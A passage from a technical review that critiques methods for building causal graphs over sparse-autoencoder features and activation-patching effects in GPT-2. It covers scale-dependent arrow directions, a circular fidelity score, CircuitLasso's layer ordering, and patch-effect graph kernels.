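W∘W is the table W with every entry squared, and tr adds up the diagonal entries. If we write A for W∘W, the exponential expands to I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 and so on. The diagonal of A² contains the loops of two arrows, the diagonal of A³ the loops of three, and higher powers the longer loops. Subtracting 64 removes the contribution of I, so h is zero only if there are no loops. An arrow of weight 0.5 from one node to another adds nothing on its own, but adding an arrow of the same weight in the opposite direction raises h to about 0.063.

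The three graphs had 226 to 260 arrows each, out of 4,032 possible ones. But the data alone can't have supplied their directions. We can rewrite the first term as

‖C − CW‖² = tr[(I − W)ᵀ CᵀC (I − W)]

so it depends on the activations only through CᵀC, which is the symmetric table of coactivations. The direction has to come from somewhere else, and in this method it comes partly from the scale of the activations.

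To see how, take two concepts, A and B, with average squared activations m_A and m_B and an average product m_AB. With the best possible weight and no penalties, the remaining error is

A → B: m_A + m_B − m_AB²/m_A

B → A: m_A + m_B − m_AB²/m_B

If m_A = 1, m_B = 4 and m_AB = 1.6, the errors are 2.44 and 4.36, so the method selects A → B. If we then measure A in units a quarter of the size, all its activations become four times as large. Then m_A is 16 and m_AB is 6.4, the errors become 17.44 and 9.76, and the arrow reverses, although the network hasn't changed. We could make the same change inside an SAE by multiplying a feature's activation by four and dividing its decoder direction by four, which wouldn't affect the reconstruction.

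An arrow from concept A to concept B means only that A's activation helps predict B's in a linear formula, given the other concepts. It can't represent one concept's effect on another, because all 64 concepts come from one SAE. Averaging over tokens also removes any record of which concept was active earlier in the question, although the aim was to trace reasoning step by step.

### What the causal fidelity score measures

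To evaluate the graphs, Meherab and colleagues introduced a causal fidelity score. They chose 20 concepts with many outgoing arrows, set each to zero, and measured how much the concepts at the ends of its arrows changed. They paired each with a randomly chosen concept and divided the first change by the second. The score is the average of these ratios, with each ratio capped at 10. They also chose the 20 concepts in other ways:

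| Choice of the 20 concepts | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most outgoing arrows | 5.65 |
| Most variable activation | 3.38 |
| Strongest activation | 2.48 |
| Random | 1.03 |

These scores would be good evidence if the researchers had zeroed the concepts in GPT-2 and run it again. But they zeroed them in the fitted formula CW. Because the formula is linear, setting c_i to zero changes the prediction for concept j by exactly c_i W_ij. The measured change is therefore

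(total activation of i) × (average weight of i's outgoing arrows)

Both quantities are already known before the supposed experiment. If the arrows were wrong about GPT-2, the score would be the same.

Very active concepts have an advantage because the first factor is larger. Activity doesn't explain the whole result, though, since choosing the most active concepts scored only 2.48. The larger advantage probably comes from having any outgoing arrows. Meherab and colleagues acknowledge that many random concepts had none. Their change is zero, so the formula divides by a minimum of 0.001, and the ratio usually reaches the cap of 10. If half the random concepts had no outgoing arrows and the ratios for the rest averaged only 1.3, the score would still be 5.65. The researchers call their score a lower bound because of the cap, but they suggest comparing only with random concepts that have outgoing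 arrows, which would be much more informative.

The score of 1.03 for random concepts is hard to reconcile with this explanation. If a fifth of the concepts had no outgoing arrows, the published formula should give a score of about 2.2 or more when random concepts are compared with one another. The researchers may have calculated the baseline differently.

The score also doesn't test whether the arrows point the right way. If we reversed every arrow, the graph would still have no loops, and concepts with many outgoing arrows would still beat concepts with none. Removing the penalty on loops lowered the score to about 4.2, but this shows only that the penalty changed the fitted weights.

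The graphs may also fail to capture reasoning. LogiQA, a test of logical deduction, had the highest score, which the researchers attribute to its clear deductive structure. But their plot of question lengths shows almost no words in the LogiQA prompts, because the dataset stores the context in separate fields. They also used the same 300 questions to fit and evaluate each graph, so the results don't show how well the arrows predict activations on new questions.

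### Taking the direction from the layers

If the units come from different layers, researchers don't have to infer the direction. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) use this fact in CircuitLasso, the method they present in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*. It fits almost the same linear formula, but allows a unit to predict only units that the network computes later. This makes loops impossible, so the method doesn't have to penalize them.

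This also prevents changes of scale from reversing the arrows. Yin and colleagues report that in 2021 Reisach and colleagues found this weakness in NOTEARS, an influential method that penalises loops with the same formula used for the concept graphs. NOTEARS could do well on artificial tests because the variables' variances happened to reveal their order, and sorting the variables by variance often worked just as well.

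CircuitLasso's arrows still represent prediction, although they can only point in directions in which an effect is possible. The researchers call the regression a "surrogate" for the network's nonlinear computation and warn against reading the weights as exact causal effects. They also point out that the error term is whatever a linear formula fails to capture, not random noise. They hope to recover a "dependency skeleton", which shows which units influence which others but not by how much.

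They tested this on 17 small transformers whose true circuits are known, comparing CircuitLasso with two methods that estimate the effects of interventions:

| Method | Average number of wrong links | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |
| The same with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |

A wrong link is one that the method missed or added by mistake, and about four-fifths of CircuitLasso's wrong links were missed ones. Counting wrong links gives much better evidence than the causal fidelity score, because the correct links don't depend on the fitted graph. In these networks, prediction combined with layer order identified the real connections about as well as estimated interventions did.

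It is less clear that this success carries over to SAE features in a language model. The researchers applied the method to GPT-2 small, using 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences from a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical examples. Many links were plausible. For example, the method linked a feature for words ending in "-self" to similar features in the four layers before it. As with other SAE features from successive layers, these links may only mean that the residual stream carried the same information forward.

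The method also linked a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suspect that the two often occur in the same sentences. Their procedure makes such links likely because it averages each feature over all the tokens in a sentence, so two features can be correlated without ever firing on the same token. If "himself" comes before "hungry", a hunger feature on the later word can't affect a "-self" feature on the earlier one, but the averages would still link them.

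For SAE features, the method also fits each pair of layers separately. If a feature in layer 3 drives one feature in layer 8 and another in layer 9, the regression from layer 8 to layer 9 omits their common cause. The version for neurons includes every earlier recorded location, so it is less prone to this problem.

The researchers describe another link, from a feature for eating to one for hunger, as running against causation, since people are usually hungry before they eat. But causes in a network need not follow the same order as causes in the world. When a network processes text about a meal, a feature for eating could easily help activate one for hunger in the next layer. The link's direction is therefore not evidence that the link is false, though it might be false for other reasons.

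In another test, Yin and colleagues used the regression to find gender-related features in a model that had learned to guess people's professions from their biographies. Removing these features and retraining the classifier gave about the same accuracy as an intervention-based method, and took 62 seconds instead of 356 on the smallest model. The result is useful in practice, but the experiment tests the choice of features in a single layer, not the arrows between layers.

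### Graphs built from interventions

Researchers need data from interventions to draw arrows that stand for effects. Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri (2026), in *Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability*, collected such data from GPT-2 small and compared ways of turning it into a graph. In their task, the model is given a prompt in which, for example, Alice gave Bob a book and Bob thanked someone, and it should continue with "Alice". They corrupted the prompt by changing the names.

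Each node in their graphs is the residual stream at one layer and one token. To measure a node's effect, they ran the corrupted prompt but restored that node to its value from the original prompt, a technique called activation patching. The effect E_u is how much restoring node u raises the logit of the correct name. They considered three kinds of link from u to a later node v:

- Covariation is the correlation between E_u and E_v across prompts.
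- Partial correlation is the same, with the effects of all other nodes held fixed.
- Causal mediation is the average of E_uv − E_u, where E_uv is the effect of restoring both nodes.

Covariation here compares when two nodes matter, whereas ordinary coactivation compares when they are active. In this respect it resembles the coactivation of causal importance that Mayner tested on weight components. It is still symmetric, however, because it is a correlation between two effects.

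The researchers then tested whether a classifier could be used to identify from a graph how they had corrupted the prompts, a task where guessing would be right half the time. In one set of tests they described each graph by its local patterns of links, and in another by the sign of each link.

| Corruptions compared | Description of the graph | Covariation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
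| Original pair | Local patterns | 91.2% | 55.2% |
| Original pair | Signs of links | 100% | 99.0% |
| Balanced pair | Local patterns | 100% | 91.7% |
| Balanced pair | Signs of links | 100% | 100% |

Covariation did better with local patterns, and the two were nearly tied with signs. The original pair is a poor test because counting the names in the prompts always told the corruptions apart. In the balanced pair the counts matched, and the prompts alone gave 55% accuracy. However, the list of patching effects, without any graph, also gave 100% accuracy on both pairs. The test shows which graphs preserve differences between two sets of prompts, but not which links are real.

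Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri left causal mediation out of this comparison because a full graph would have required restoring 7,140 pairs of nodes for every prompt. They instead tested only 50 links from each of four groups, measuring how much restoring node u influenced the activation of node v. The average influence was 0.37 for the strongest covariation links, 0.31 for the strongest partial correlations, 0.12 for random links and 0.10 for weak covariation links.

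So strong covariation seems useful for finding pairs in which one node affects the other. But even among random links, the influence was statistically significant in 29 of 50 cases. Residual-stream nodes make this test fairly easy to pass, since anything restored at one layer tends to persist at the same token in later layers. The strongest covariation links may often join neighbouring layers at one token, where an effect is almost guaranteed. A fairer comparison would match the random links to the strongest ones for distance and token position.

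Another problem is that the formula for causal mediation, E_uv − E_u, does not reliably measure mediation. Suppose restoring u raises the logit by 2, entirely by restoring v. Restoring v as well then adds nothing, so the formula gives 0 even though v mediates the whole effect. If v instead contributes 1 through a separate route, the formula gives 1 even though v mediates nothing. The researchers interpret a large positive value as mediation, but it may only mean that v affects the logit independently of u. A full graph built from this formula would therefore contain real effects on the output, but its arrows could misidentify which nodes act through which others.

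In the main graphs, Fernandez-Boullon and Olivieri set the direction of each arrow by layer and then by token. When they dropped this rule for the balanced pair, accuracy stayed at 100%, so the test couldn't have shown a benefit from adding direction.
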